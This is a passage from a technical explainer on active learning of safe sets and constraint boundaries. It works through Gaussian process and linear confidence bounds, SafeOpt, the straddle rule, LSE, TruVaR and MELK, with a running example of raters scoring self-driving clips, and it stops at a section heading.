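# Active learning of safe sets and constraint boundaries with formal sample guarantees

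## What does it mean to learn a safe set by choosing what to test?

Active learning of safe sets is a branch of machine learning and experimental design for finding out which options are safe when the only way to learn about an option is to test it, and tests are expensive or dangerous. The options might be drug doses, settings for a robot's controller or manoeuvres of a self-driving car. A learning algorithm picks an option, receives a noisy measurement of its safety, updates its estimate and picks again. Many methods come with theorems that, under stated assumptions, bound the number of tests the algorithm needs or the probability that it tests something unsafe. The field draws on bandit theory (the mathematics of repeated choice under uncertainty) and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to search for the best setting of a system that is expensive to test.

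Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, set out the version of the problem that much later work has adopted. Each option x in a finite set has an unknown safety value f(x), which is higher for safer options. An option is safe when f(x) ≥ h, where h is a threshold fixed in advance. The safe set contains every safe option, and its edge is the constraint boundary. A query tests one chosen option and returns y = f(x) + noise. The gap Δ = |f(x) − h| measures how far an option's safety value lies from the threshold. Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, give the example of a survey boat using sonar to find the part of a channel at least 20 metres deep with as few soundings as possible.

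The example from here on is a driving agent, meaning software that drives a car. Raters watch clips a few seconds long and score each from 0 to 10 for safety. We describe each clip by x, the car's speed and its distance to the car in front. The safety value f(x) is the average score a very large panel would give to clips with that speed and distance, and a clip counts as safe if f(x) is at least 5. Noise includes one rater's departure from that average and the effect of anything x leaves out, such as rain. So f measures safety as the panel judges it, which may differ from the true risk of a crash.

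Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis, collects such scores. At selected moments in its driving recordings, expert labellers rate three possible five-second continuations from 0 to 10. One reason for using people, according to the dataset paper *WOD-E2E* (2025), is that a common automatic metric heavily penalises leaving the road, even where swerving partly off it is a reasonable way to avoid an emergency.

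### Why the choice of test matters

Suppose the speed is fixed and the distance to the car in front ranges from 0 to 100 metres. Suppose also that a longer distance is never less safe, so one unknown distance divides the unsafe clips from the safe ones. We assume for now that raters make no errors. An even grid, with one clip every 10 centimetres, takes about 1,000 ratings and locates the dividing distance to a thousandth of the range.

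Bisection needs ten ratings, starting with a clip at 50 metres. If the raters call it safe, the boundary lies at or below 50, so no clip above that needs a rating and the next clip comes from 25 metres. If they call it unsafe, the next comes from 75. Each answer halves the interval that could contain the boundary, and because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten answers shrink it from 100 metres to just under 10 centimetres. In general, finding the boundary to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) queries by bisection and on the order of 1/ε by grid or random sampling. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, and Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, both use this case to show an exponential saving.

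Much of the saving depends on the assumption that there is a single dividing point, and Dasgupta shows that the saving can vanish without it. Suppose every distance is safe except for one narrow pocket that covers a fraction ε of the range. A "safe" answer at 30 metres then rules out a pocket at 30 metres and almost nothing else. Any method may need to test on the order of 1/ε places before it finds the pocket, and only then can it bisect to locate the two edges. This case matters in practice because safety engineers worry about small pockets of bad behaviour. Methods that promise large savings have to assume something that makes such pockets impossible or easy to find.

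When answers are noisy, a single wrong one can make plain bisection discard the half that contains the boundary, and no later answer can restore it. Price and Zhou avoid this by keeping every candidate boundary and only lowering the weight of those inconsistent with an answer. Noise also means that clips need more ratings the closer they are to the boundary, and when the gap Δ is 0, no finite number of ratings can establish which side a clip is on. Mason and colleagues therefore let the user set a tolerance around the threshold, within which the algorithm may stop without deciding which side a clip is on.

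### When a test can itself do harm

If the boundary lies at 37 metres, six of the ten clips that bisection picks fall on the unsafe side. Querying an unsafe option is a violation, and how much it matters depends on what the test physically involves.

Sometimes the only downside of testing an unsafe option is the time it takes. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) considers a car maker that must choose one controller from a set. Travel time is easy to compute, while safety and comfort need human judgement. The controllers run in a simulator, so the algorithm may try unsafe ones, and only the controller it finally recommends has to be safe.

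In other applications, every test has to be safe. Sui and colleagues had in mind patients with spinal cord injuries, for whom a badly chosen electrical stimulus causes pain, and robots that a bad controller setting can break. They point out that methods for mapping a threshold generally sample on both sides of it, so some of their tests are unsafe. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) call the setting that allows unsafe tests constrained Bayesian optimisation and the one that forbids them safe Bayesian optimisation. Between the two they place a variant that allows a limited number of failures.

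Safe-only testing usually achieves less than unrestricted testing, and it requires a seed set, a few options known to be safe before learning starts, because otherwise the algorithm has no permissible first query. The algorithm also has to approach the boundary from the safe side. In a small test by Lindner and colleagues, with ten options spaced evenly along a line, a rule restricted to options already certified as safe needed far more queries than one free to test anything, partly because it picked the certified option with the highest reward instead of the most informative one. On their other test problems, where the safe options were not guaranteed to be connected, the restricted rule got stuck.

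Labelling recorded clips, like testing in a simulator, endangers nobody. Any near-miss in a clip has already happened, so an algorithm can select as many alarming clips as needed for a rater to label. But if it selects a combination of speed and distance that no recording covers, someone has to produce that behaviour, and a test on a public road must itself be safe.

The two activities often occur in the same training loop. The method in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) alternates between them. The agent generates new trajectories with its current policy, and then an evaluator sees the ones that contain enough unfamiliar states and labels their segments safe or unsafe. This selection rule reduces the time the evaluator spends labelling, but it doesn't make the driving that produced the trajectories any safer.

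One way to get clips of dangerous behaviour safely is to synthesise them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a model of the environment, used it to generate hypothetical behaviour, some of it deliberately bad, and asked for labels on this behaviour. In a two-dimensional navigation task with simulated users, their method learned to recognise every unsafe state, while the baselines recognised none and agents trained with the baselines failed 75% of the time.

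Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people scoring synthetic clips 50 frames long. They built the environment model from recordings of contractors, who spent 160 person-hours exploring the original environment with instructions to stay safe. The contractors still made a small number of safety violations, so the method moved the hazard to the recording stage and made it much smaller, but did not eliminate it. When the researchers threw out every recording that contained an unsafe state and rebuilt the system, its safety in use did not change significantly.

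### Four promises that are easy to confuse

A paper in this field may announce a "safety guarantee" and mean any of several things. In terms of the driving clips, a theorem might promise:

- a query limit: the algorithm finishes after at most so many ratings;
- a violation limit: it tests unsafe options rarely or never while it learns;
- a correct final set: its sorting of all clips into safe and unsafe is right, up to a tolerance;
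- a good final choice: the one option it recommends is safe and close to the best available.

None of these implies the others. An algorithm that only ever tests its seed set commits no violations but learns nothing about the points outside it. Bisection returns a correct set after few queries, but more than half of those queries may be violations. An algorithm can also find the best safe controller long before it has located the whole boundary, because once it knows a faster controller is safe, it doesn't need to check whether slower ones are.

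The main results in the field combine the promises differently. Mason and colleagues prove a query limit and a correct final set, but put no limit on violations. The set is correct within a tolerance, so it contains every option that clears the threshold h by a margin but may also contain some that fall slightly short. A user who cannot accept any unsafe option in the set would first have to raise h by that margin. Lindner and colleagues prove a query limit and a good final choice, but leave many options unclassified. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm SafeOpt never tests an unsafe option and, after a bounded number of queries, recommends a near-best one. The comparison includes only options that a cautious learner could reach from the seed set, so SafeOpt may miss a better option on the far side of an unsafe region.

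Some results also guarantee correctness without bounding the number of queries. Chirra and colleagues show that their idealised classifier errs only by calling some safe states unsafe, provided the evaluator labels every segment correctly and the feedback covers every state. They do not establish how many labels that coverage takes.

### How one answer bears on other options

We can use a rating of one clip to learn about other clips only if we assume how their safety values are related. For bisection, we assumed that safety never falls as distance grows. When more than one number describes each clip, most of the theory relies on one of two families of models.

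The linear model is the simpler:

f(x) = θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

The x's are the known features of the option and the θ's are unknown weights. For the clips, f might be 5 − 0.2 × speed + 0.1 × distance, with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The 5 is the weight of a feature that always equals 1. With the threshold at 5, the boundary is the line where distance equals twice the speed, which is the two-second rule taught to drivers. Only the three weights are unknown, so every rating helps estimate the value of every clip, including unrated ones. The same form can also handle yes-or-no answers. Lindner and colleagues treat the safety value as a probability between 0 and 1 and each answer as a noisy reading of it.

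Straight lines are often wrong, though. Raters may care a great deal about the difference between 10 and 20 metres and not at all about the difference between 80 and 90. A Gaussian process (GP) allows for curves. Instead of a formula with a few weights, it gives every option a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values,

f(x) ~ N(μ(x), σ(x)²),

where μ(x) is the predicted value and σ(x) the standard deviation, which is small near options with many ratings and large far from them. The kernel decides what "near" means. It is a function that states how similar two options are, and a common choice is

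k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

This equals 1 for identical options and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the lengthscale ℓ sets.

Suppose scores are measured from their overall average, the standard deviation before any rating is 1, and the noise has variance 0.25. One clip then receives a score one point above average. For a clip a little under half a lengthscale away, with similarity 0.9, the prediction rises to 0.9/1.25 = 0.72 and the standard deviation drops from 1 to 0.59. For a clip a little over two lengthscales away, with similarity 0.1, the prediction rises only to 0.08 and the standard deviation barely changes. The lengthscale ℓ therefore determines how far a rating's influence extends. If ℓ is too long, the model will certify clips as safe without enough evidence.

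The two families are closely related, because a kernel is equivalent to a long, possibly infinite, list of features, and a function that fits the kernel is a linear function of those features. Mason and colleagues use this to cover both cases with one algorithm, and they add a term for the error that remains when f does not quite fit. The guarantees for GP methods usually also need an upper limit B on f's RKHS norm, the kernel's measure of complexity, which is larger for functions that vary more sharply. A function with a narrow unsafe pocket of the kind that makes bisection fail has a large norm under a smooth kernel, so choosing a modest B amounts to assuming that f has no such pocket.

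### What the failure probability covers

No guarantee from noisy answers can be certain, so each comes with a failure probability δ, often 0.05. In the GP results, δ applies to the whole run, so a value of 0.05 does not mean that 5% of the tests will be unsafe. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) give the underlying condition in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*: with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds enclose f(x) simultaneously for all options and at all times. SafeOpt's theorem has the same form, with one δ covering both the safety of every query and the quality of the final choice. If δ applied separately to each test instead, and each of 100 independent tests had a 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one violation would be above 99%.

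The safety function f is fixed, so the randomness comes from the answers. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the probability concerns the process that generates the data. If the entire labelling campaign were repeated many times with fresh rater noise, at most one campaign in twenty would go wrong somewhere. In a campaign that does go wrong, δ does not limit how many violations occur or how serious they are.

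These guarantees depend on their assumptions. For SafeOpt, they include a suitable kernel, a valid B, a safe seed set, noise that averages out to zero, and a valid Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how fast f can change from one option to the next. If any of these assumptions is false, the true chance of failure can be far above δ, and the calculation won't reveal it. Errors that raters share are a separate problem. If video makes the gap to the next car look longer than it is, the whole panel will rate tailgating as safer than it is, and more ratings will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong boundary.

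## How can a few noisy answers certify an option nobody has tested?

To certify an untested option, a learner computes an interval for its safety value and checks that the whole interval lies above the threshold. Almost every method discussed here uses the same form,

μ(x) ± βσ(x),

where β, the confidence multiplier, is the number of standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Tests of related options fix μ and σ. The difficulty lies in choosing β so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no interval is wrong for any option at any time. A family of intervals with this property is a uniform confidence interval. Safety then follows by simple logic: if every interval contains f(x), any option whose interval lies above the threshold is safe, whether or not anyone has tested it.

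### Why an ordinary 95% interval is not enough

A 95% interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the estimate is valid for one option, chosen in advance and checked once. Suppose 1,000 clips all fall just short of the threshold, raters score each one separately, and the learner certifies every clip whose interval lies above the threshold. An interval lies entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time, so the learner certifies about 25 unsafe clips. If it tests only certified options, its next test will be one of these unsafe clips.

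Recomputing an interval as scores arrive causes the same problem. If raters keep scoring a single clip and the learner computes a new 95% interval after each score, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19% after ten scores and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as scoring continues.

A subtler problem arises when the learner uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. It may move on from a clip as soon as the average score looks good and ask for more scores when it looks bad. This biases the averages upwards, because the extra scores correct unlucky early results but not lucky ones. The textbook formula assumes that the answers don't influence which scores are collected.

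One remedy is to divide δ among all the options and all the times. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, prove that for a finite set of |D| options it suffices to take

β = √(2 ln(|D| π²t² / 6δ))

at the t-th query. With δ = 0.05, this gives 4.0 for a single option at the tenth query and 5.5 for 1,000 options. The increase is small because the tail of a bell curve falls so steeply that a little extra width pays for a great many more intervals. Adaptive choice does no harm here either. Whatever rule picked the queries, f(x) still has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) once the answers are in.

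This argument assumes that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the noise is Gaussian. Most theorems about safe learning instead assume that f is fixed and unknown, with an RKHS norm of at most B. Srinivas and colleagues note that neither assumption implies the other, because a function drawn from the process almost surely has an infinite norm under the same kernel. For a fixed f, the proof has to control the noise in the answers directly.

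### The linear case, step by step

In the linear model, f(x) = θᵀx and the t-th answer is yₜ = θᵀxₜ + εₜ. The proof requires the noise εₜ to be sub-Gaussian with constant R, meaning that, given everything seen so far, the average of exp(sεₜ) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every number s. In words, the noise averages out to zero and large errors are about as rare as, or rarer than, under a bell curve with standard deviation R. Scores between 0 and 10 satisfy this with R = 5, and yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0 satisfy it with R = ½.

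Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, start from the regularised least-squares estimate of the weights,

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xᵢyᵢ, with V = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The matrix V is the design matrix. It records which directions of feature space the queries have explored, and the small positive number λ keeps it invertible before there are many answers. Substituting the formula for the answers gives the exact error of a prediction:

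xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ = xᵀV⁻¹S − λxᵀV⁻¹θ, with S = Σ εᵢxᵢ.

The first term comes from noise and the second from the pull of λ towards zero. If the weight vector θ has length at most B, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths) bounds the size of the error by

√(xᵀV⁻¹x) × ( √(SᵀV⁻¹S) + √λ B ).

The first factor depends on x and the queries, but not on the answers. The bracket does not depend on x, so a single bound on the accumulated noise √(SᵀV⁻¹S) covers every option at once, tested or not, without dividing δ among the options.

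To bound the accumulated noise at all times, the proof uses an argument about betting. Imagine a gambler who bets, at each query, that the noise will push S in some fixed direction. The sub-Gaussian condition lets one write down a formula for the gambler's wealth that starts at 1 and, on average, never grows. Averaging over all directions, with bell-shaped weights, gives a combined wealth of

√(λᵈ / det V) × exp(SᵀV⁻¹S / 2R²),

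where d is the number of features and det V is the determinant of V, a measure of the total volume of information collected. A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. The same holds if the gambler stops at a moment that depends on the answers, so the proof lets the gambler stop at the first moment the bound fails. The chance that such a moment ever comes is at most δ. Adaptive queries cause no difficulty, because the learner commits to xₜ before the noise in that answer arrives. Solving for S, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all times,

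√(SᵀV⁻¹S) ≤ R √( ln(det V / λᵈ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

For example, suppose x = (1, u) describes each clip, where u runs from −1 for the shortest distance to 1 for the longest, and safety is measured from the threshold. Raters score ten clips at u = −1 and ten at u = 1, with λ = 1, R = 1, B = 2 and δ = 0.05. The design matrix V then has 21 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, and the bracket is √(ln 441 + 5.99) + 2 = 5.5. At the two ends, the first factor is √(2/21) = 0.31, so the interval is ±1.7 points. At u = 0, where no clips were rated, the factor is √(1/21) = 0.22, so the interval is ±1.2 points. If the model predicts a score more than 1.2 points above the threshold at u = 0, it certifies a clip that no rater has seen.

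If raters had scored all twenty clips in the middle, the factor at the ends would be 1.02, more than three times as large. More scores in the middle would barely reduce it, because they carry no information about how safety changes with distance.

### The price of reacting to answers

The interval is narrower when someone fixes all the queries before seeing any answers. The noise in a prediction is then a single number with a known spread, and one can divide δ among the options alone. Lindner and colleagues set the two kinds of interval side by side. For queries fixed in advance the multiplier on √(xᵀV⁻¹x), with unit noise, is

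√(2 ln(|X|/δ))

for a set of |X| options, with no mention of the number of features. For adaptive queries it grows roughly as √d, because the bound has to cover noise in all d directions: a learner that reacts to answers may have steered its queries along whichever direction the noise had already distorted.

With 1,000 options and δ = 0.05, the fixed multiplier is 4.5 in any dimension. After 1,000 adaptive queries, with feature vectors of length at most 1 and λ = B = 1, the adaptive multiplier is at most 5.8 for three features and 16.7 for a hundred. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, a multiplier of 16.7 requires about fourteen times as many ratings as one of 4.5 for the same precision. Lindner and colleagues avoid most of these extra ratings by fixing the queries within each batch and adapting only between batches.

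The advantage depends on having few options. If the options fill a grid with ten values for each of d features, |X| is 10ᵈ and the fixed multiplier also grows as √d. The adaptive interval was itself a large improvement over earlier work. At 1,000 queries and three features, an earlier bound by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, as quoted by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, gives a multiplier of about 211.

### From straight lines to curves

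A Gaussian process makes its predictions with two formulas. Let y be the list of answers, K the table of kernel similarities between the tested options, and k(x) the list of similarities between x and each of them. Then

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x),

where λ is now the noise variance that the model assumes. The prediction is a weighted sum of the answers. In the second formula, k(x, x) is the variance before any test, usually 1, and the subtracted term is the part that testing removes. With the kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′ these formulas give back the regularised linear estimate, and σ(x) equals √λ times the factor √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

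The answers y do not appear in the second formula. If a clip gets an unexpectedly low score, the prediction moves but the interval does not widen. If the model's lengthscale is too long, its intervals therefore stay just as narrow after answers that contradict it, unless someone changes the kernel.

The multiplier also depends on two more quantities. The first is the RKHS norm. A function built from bumps, f(x) = Σ aᵢk(x, zᵢ), has the squared norm Σ aᵢaⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs of bumps. A single bump of height 1 has norm 1. Sharper changes require a larger norm. For example, a function that equals 1 at one option and −1 at another with similarity 0.9 has a norm of at least about 4.5. If the norm of f is at most B and k(x, x) = 1 for every option, f can differ between two options by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, x′)). With B = 1, f can therefore change by at most about 0.45 between options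 with similarity 0.9.

The second is the information gain γ, the most that t queries could reveal about f:

γ = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum runs over all choices of t options. With unit noise, ten answers about the same clip have an information value of 1.2, and ten answers about completely unrelated clips have 3.5. When every option resembles many others, new queries soon repeat what the learner already knows and γ grows slowly. Srinivas and colleagues prove that it grows at most in proportion to d ln t for linear functions of d features and to (ln t)ᵈ⁺¹ for the squared-exponential kernel, the smooth one used in the examples here. For the Matérn family, which allows rougher functions, their limit is a power of t.

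### Three values of β

Sui and colleagues took the multiplier for SafeOpt from Srinivas and colleagues. Written for a norm of at most B, it is

β = √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)).

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, replaced it with

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B accounts for how much a smooth function may vary between the tested options, and the square root accounts for the noise. The original betting argument fails for kernels with infinitely many features because its bound grows with the number of features. Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof extends the argument to these kernels by averaging over random functions instead of directions.

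To compare the two, take t = 10, δ = 0.05, B = 1 and R = 1, and suppose the user has an upper limit of 5 on γ. The sums are

√(2 + 300 × 5 × (ln 200)³) = √(2 + 1,500 × 148.7) ≈ 472

1 + √(2 × (5 + 1 + ln 20)) = 1 + √18.0 ≈ 5.2.

Users usually use an upper bound on γ because finding its exact value is a hard search problem. For ten answers with unit noise, γ is at most 3.5, and that value gives multipliers of 393 and 4.9.

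The difference determines whether the theory is usable. Suppose the prediction for a clip is one point above the threshold and raters score the clip repeatedly with unit noise. Certifying it takes about 223,000 scores with a multiplier of 472 and 27 with a multiplier of 5.2. These counts treat the multipliers as fixed, although they grow with t. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation of SafeOpt they know of uses a guess instead, such as 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee and led to unsafe queries in their simulations.

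They also draw attention to a third multiplier, which follows from carrying the linear argument of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues over to kernels:

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

This formula replaces the maximum over all possible queries with the value for the queries the learner made, so a computer can evaluate it directly from K. With unit noise, B = 1 and ten answers, it gives 3.9 if all the answers concern one clip and 4.6 if they concern ten unrelated clips. Fiedler and colleagues point out that it comes from a 2012 result, five years older than Chowdhury and Gopalan's, that machine-learning researchers have rarely used. The user still has to supply B and R, which cannot be computed from K.

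Despite this progress, β in bounds of this kind still grows with the square root of γ, and the average width of the intervals at the tested options behaves like γ/√t. For rough kernels, γ may grow so fast that the bound never shrinks. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes this problem in optimisation. Chowdhury and Gopalan's argument, it notes, improved the older results only by logarithmic factors, so for certain kernels the argument still could not show that the algorithm of Srinivas and colleagues approaches the best option.

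The interval can also be wider than necessary because the constant R has to allow for the worst noise the scale permits. Scores from 0 to 10 satisfy the condition with R = 5 even when most raters differ by only a point, and using 5 when 1 would be enough makes the noise part of the interval five times as wide. For yes-or-no answers, R = ½ corresponds to a variance of 0.25, but if 99% of raters call a clip safe, the variance is only about 0.01. *Open Problem* (2024) poses the problem of finding a bound that uses this lower variance, and argues that the existing interval is probably tight for sub-Gaussian noise in general but not for yes-or-no answers. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a bound for kernel models that adapts to a running estimate of the noise variance and does not grow with the number of features.

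### One answer, worked through

Take a single dimension, a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1, a prior variance of 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1, so that λ = 0.01. The threshold is 0. The learner tests the option at x = 0 and receives the answer 1. For any other option with similarity k = exp(−x²/2) to the tested one, the formulas reduce to

μ(x) = k/1.01 and σ(x)² = 1 − k²/1.01.

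The learner certifies x when μ(x) − βσ(x) is at least 0.

| Distance from the tested option | μ | σ | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.56 | −0.29 | −1.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | −2.59 |

With β = 2, certification requires a similarity of at least 0.90, which holds up to a distance of 0.46. With β = 4, it requires at least 0.975, which holds up to a distance of 0.22. The predictions are the same for both values of β and stay well above the threshold far beyond either distance. Certification stops because σ grows with distance. At a distance of 0.6, the prediction is still 0.83, but σ is too large to rule out a value below 0.

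Neither 2 nor 4 comes from a proof. If B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the computable multiplier is 1 + √(ln 101 + 5.99) = 4.3 and certifies options up to 0.21 away. If the user assumes only B = 2, the multiplier rises to 5.3 and the distance drops to 0.16. The SafeOpt paper's multiplier is about 136 at this first query, and any multiplier above 10 fails to certify even the option just tested.

Human raters usually make errors larger than 0.1. With unit noise, a single score of 1 certifies nothing at either β. To certify even the option they scored, raters would have to give it an average of 1 over five scores at β = 2, or over seventeen scores with the computable multiplier at B = 1.

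### Certified, possible and undecided options

The interval for option x runs from ℓ(x) to u(x). The certified set contains the options with ℓ(x) ≥ h, and the possible set contains those with u(x) ≥ h. As long as the intervals contain the true values, the true safe set contains the certified set and lies inside the possible set. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) call these the pessimistic and optimistic sets in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, a study of robots that must explore without hitting unknown obstacles. Options in the possible set but outside the certified set are undecided, and learning the boundary means shrinking that group.

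In the one-answer example, u(x) is above 0 everywhere, so the learner has ruled out nothing. If the answer had been −1, then with β = 2 the learner would have ruled out everything within 0.46 as unsafe and certified nothing.

A new answer can push a lower bound down, because the prediction moves and β grows. Sui and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues therefore keep each option's highest lower bound and lowest upper bound so far. This does not increase the probability of failure, because the guarantee already requires all the intervals to hold at once. The certified set can then only grow. Keeping these bounds also provides a limited check on the guarantee. If an option's highest lower bound ever exceeds its lowest upper bound, at least one of them is wrong, so either the failure allowed with probability δ has happened or one of the assumptions is false.

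SafeOpt in its original form certifies options in a different way. It uses the Gaussian process only for options already in the certified set, and extends safety from there with the Lipschitz constant L. An option x′ joins the set if some certified x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Sui and colleagues mention that it is easy to add the direct rule, under which an option also qualifies if its own lower bound clears the threshold. In the one-answer example, the direct rule certifies less than the Lipschitz rule, even though it uses the whole model. A function with norm at most B under this kernel cannot have a slope steeper than B divided by the lengthscale, so B = 1 implies L = 1. With the multiplier of 4.3, the lower bound at the tested option is 0.57, so the Lipschitz rule certifies everything within a distance of 0.57, compared with 0.21 for the direct rule. The direct rule certifies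 less because β multiplies the whole of σ(x). Far from the data, most of σ(x) reflects distance, and a multiplier of B would be enough for that part, but β also includes the allowance for noise.

L is also easier to discuss with an engineer than B. In the driving example, L might be a tenth of a point per metre. A clip certified at 1.5 points above the threshold would then let the rule certify clips with up to 15 metres less distance at the same speed. But real safety values can drop abruptly. If scores fall more steeply than L allows at the distance below which the car can no longer brake in time, the rule will certify clips below that distance.

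## How many queries does it take to map the boundary when unsafe tests are allowed?

Level set estimation is the task of sorting every option into those above the threshold h and those below it. Here the learner may test unsafe options as freely as safe ones, as when raters score recorded clips, so algorithms are judged only by how many queries they need. The learner classifies an option once its confidence interval lies entirely above or below h, and leaves it undecided until then. An algorithm for this task needs a rule for choosing the next query and a rule for stopping.

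### The price of a close call

Take a single option and noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n answers falls on the wrong side of the threshold with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2σ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = 2σ² ln(1/δ) / Δ².

With σ = 0.1, Δ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 600 queries. The count depends on the noise and the gap only through their ratio. If a single rater typically differs from the panel's average by one point, a clip with a true score of 5.1 also takes about 600 ratings, while a clip at 6 takes six and a clip at 7 takes two.

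Halving an option's gap to the boundary quadruples the number of queries it needs, so most queries go to the options nearest the boundary. Suppose raters score every clip separately, and the 20 clips on the safe side have gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 points, and so on up to 2. The closest clip takes more than 60% of the ratings spent on those 20.

With a tolerance of ε around the threshold, no option needs more than about 2σ² ln(1/δ)/ε² queries. If ε is half a point, the clip at 5.1 needs about 24 ratings instead of 600.

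### From the straddle rule to variance reduction

A learner that always tests the option it is most likely to misclassify can get stuck on options near the threshold, as Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025) explain in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*. Suppose the prediction for clip A lies exactly on the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the prediction for clip B lies half a point above it with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of misclassification is 50% for A and 31% for B, so the learner keeps testing A, whose value it already knows almost exactly, and neglects B.

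The straddle rule, from Bryan and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning for Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, avoids this by testing the option with the highest value of

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

This score is the distance by which the 95% interval reaches across the threshold. It is 0.10 for clip A and 1.46 for clip B, so B comes first. Bryan and colleagues used their methods to compute confidence intervals for seven cosmological parameters and cut the computation by an order of magnitude. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (Shekhar and Javidi, 2019) reports that the straddle rule did best among the several selection rules Bryan and colleagues tried. The rule had no guarantee because intervals of 1.96 standard deviations are too narrow to hold for all options at all times.

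Gotovos, Casati, Hitz and Krause added a guarantee in 2013 with an algorithm called LSE. It uses the straddle score but replaces 1.96 with a multiplier β large enough for a uniform confidence interval. It also stores the tightest bounds found so far for each option and stops testing an option once its interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

The proof is short. Because the bounds only tighten, the highest remaining score never rises, so after T queries it is at most the average of all T scores. Each score is at most βσ(x) for the option tested, and the information gain γ limits how large these standard deviations can be in total. Apart from a constant that depends on the noise, LSE therefore reaches tolerance ε after about

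T = β²γ / ε²

queries. The formula resembles the one for a single option. β² has taken the place of 2 ln(1/δ), and γ measures roughly how many separate things there are to learn about f.

Both rules score an option by its own interval, although testing one option can reveal more about others than about itself. Truncated variance reduction (TruVaR), which Bogunovic, Scarlett, Krause and Cevher published in 2016, instead tests the option that would most reduce the total variance of all undecided options. The learner can compute this reduction before testing because σ(x) depends on which options it tests, not on the results. Reductions below a current target don't count, hence "truncated", and the target drops once every undecided option has reached it. TruVaR also handles queries that differ in price or noise. Shekhar and Javidi note that its bounds match those of LSE when all queries have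 the same price and noise.

### MELK, round by round

Mason and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They first derived a lower bound on the number of queries any method needs, then built an algorithm, MELK, to imitate the query allocation that would attain it. Round t aims for an accuracy of 2⁻ᵗ (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on). For a linear function, each round has four steps.

1. Design. The algorithm chooses λ(x), the share of queries that each option will receive. It picks the shares that minimise the largest value of xᵀA⁻¹x among the undecided options, where A = Σ λ(x)xxᵀ. With unit noise, xᵀA⁻¹x divided by the number of queries is the variance of the prediction for x.
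2. Sample. It draws options at random in these shares and tests them. The number of tests is proportional to 4ᵗ times the value it has just minimised.
3. Classify. It declares an option safe if the new estimate exceeds h by more than 2 × 2⁻ᵗ, and unsafe if the estimate falls short of h by more than that.
4. Halve. It halves the accuracy target and starts again with the options still undecided. It stops when none are left or when the target is down to a quarter of the user's tolerance.

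With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate for an undecided option in every round t is within 2⁻ᵗ of the truth. When this holds, the algorithm makes no wrong classifications, and by the end of round t it has classified every option with a gap above 3 × 2⁻ᵗ. The guarantee covers all rounds at once because the algorithm allots a failure probability of δ/(2t²) to round t, and these amounts sum to less than δ.

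The design may well query options that are already decided. Suppose that among the clips x = (1, u) from the earlier linear example, only the clip at u = 0 is undecided. Ten ratings at each end estimate its value just as precisely as twenty ratings of the clip itself. On a grid of 900 options with a curved boundary, Mason and colleagues found that MELK spread its early queries almost evenly, then moved to the boundary, and finally tested only the options with the smallest gaps. Its overall allocation was nearly identical to the ideal one.

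The threshold can also be relative, for example 80% of the highest safety value of any option. Earlier methods estimated that highest value first. A related algorithm, MILK, compares options in pairs and doesn't need to estimate the threshold.

### How close is MELK to the minimum?
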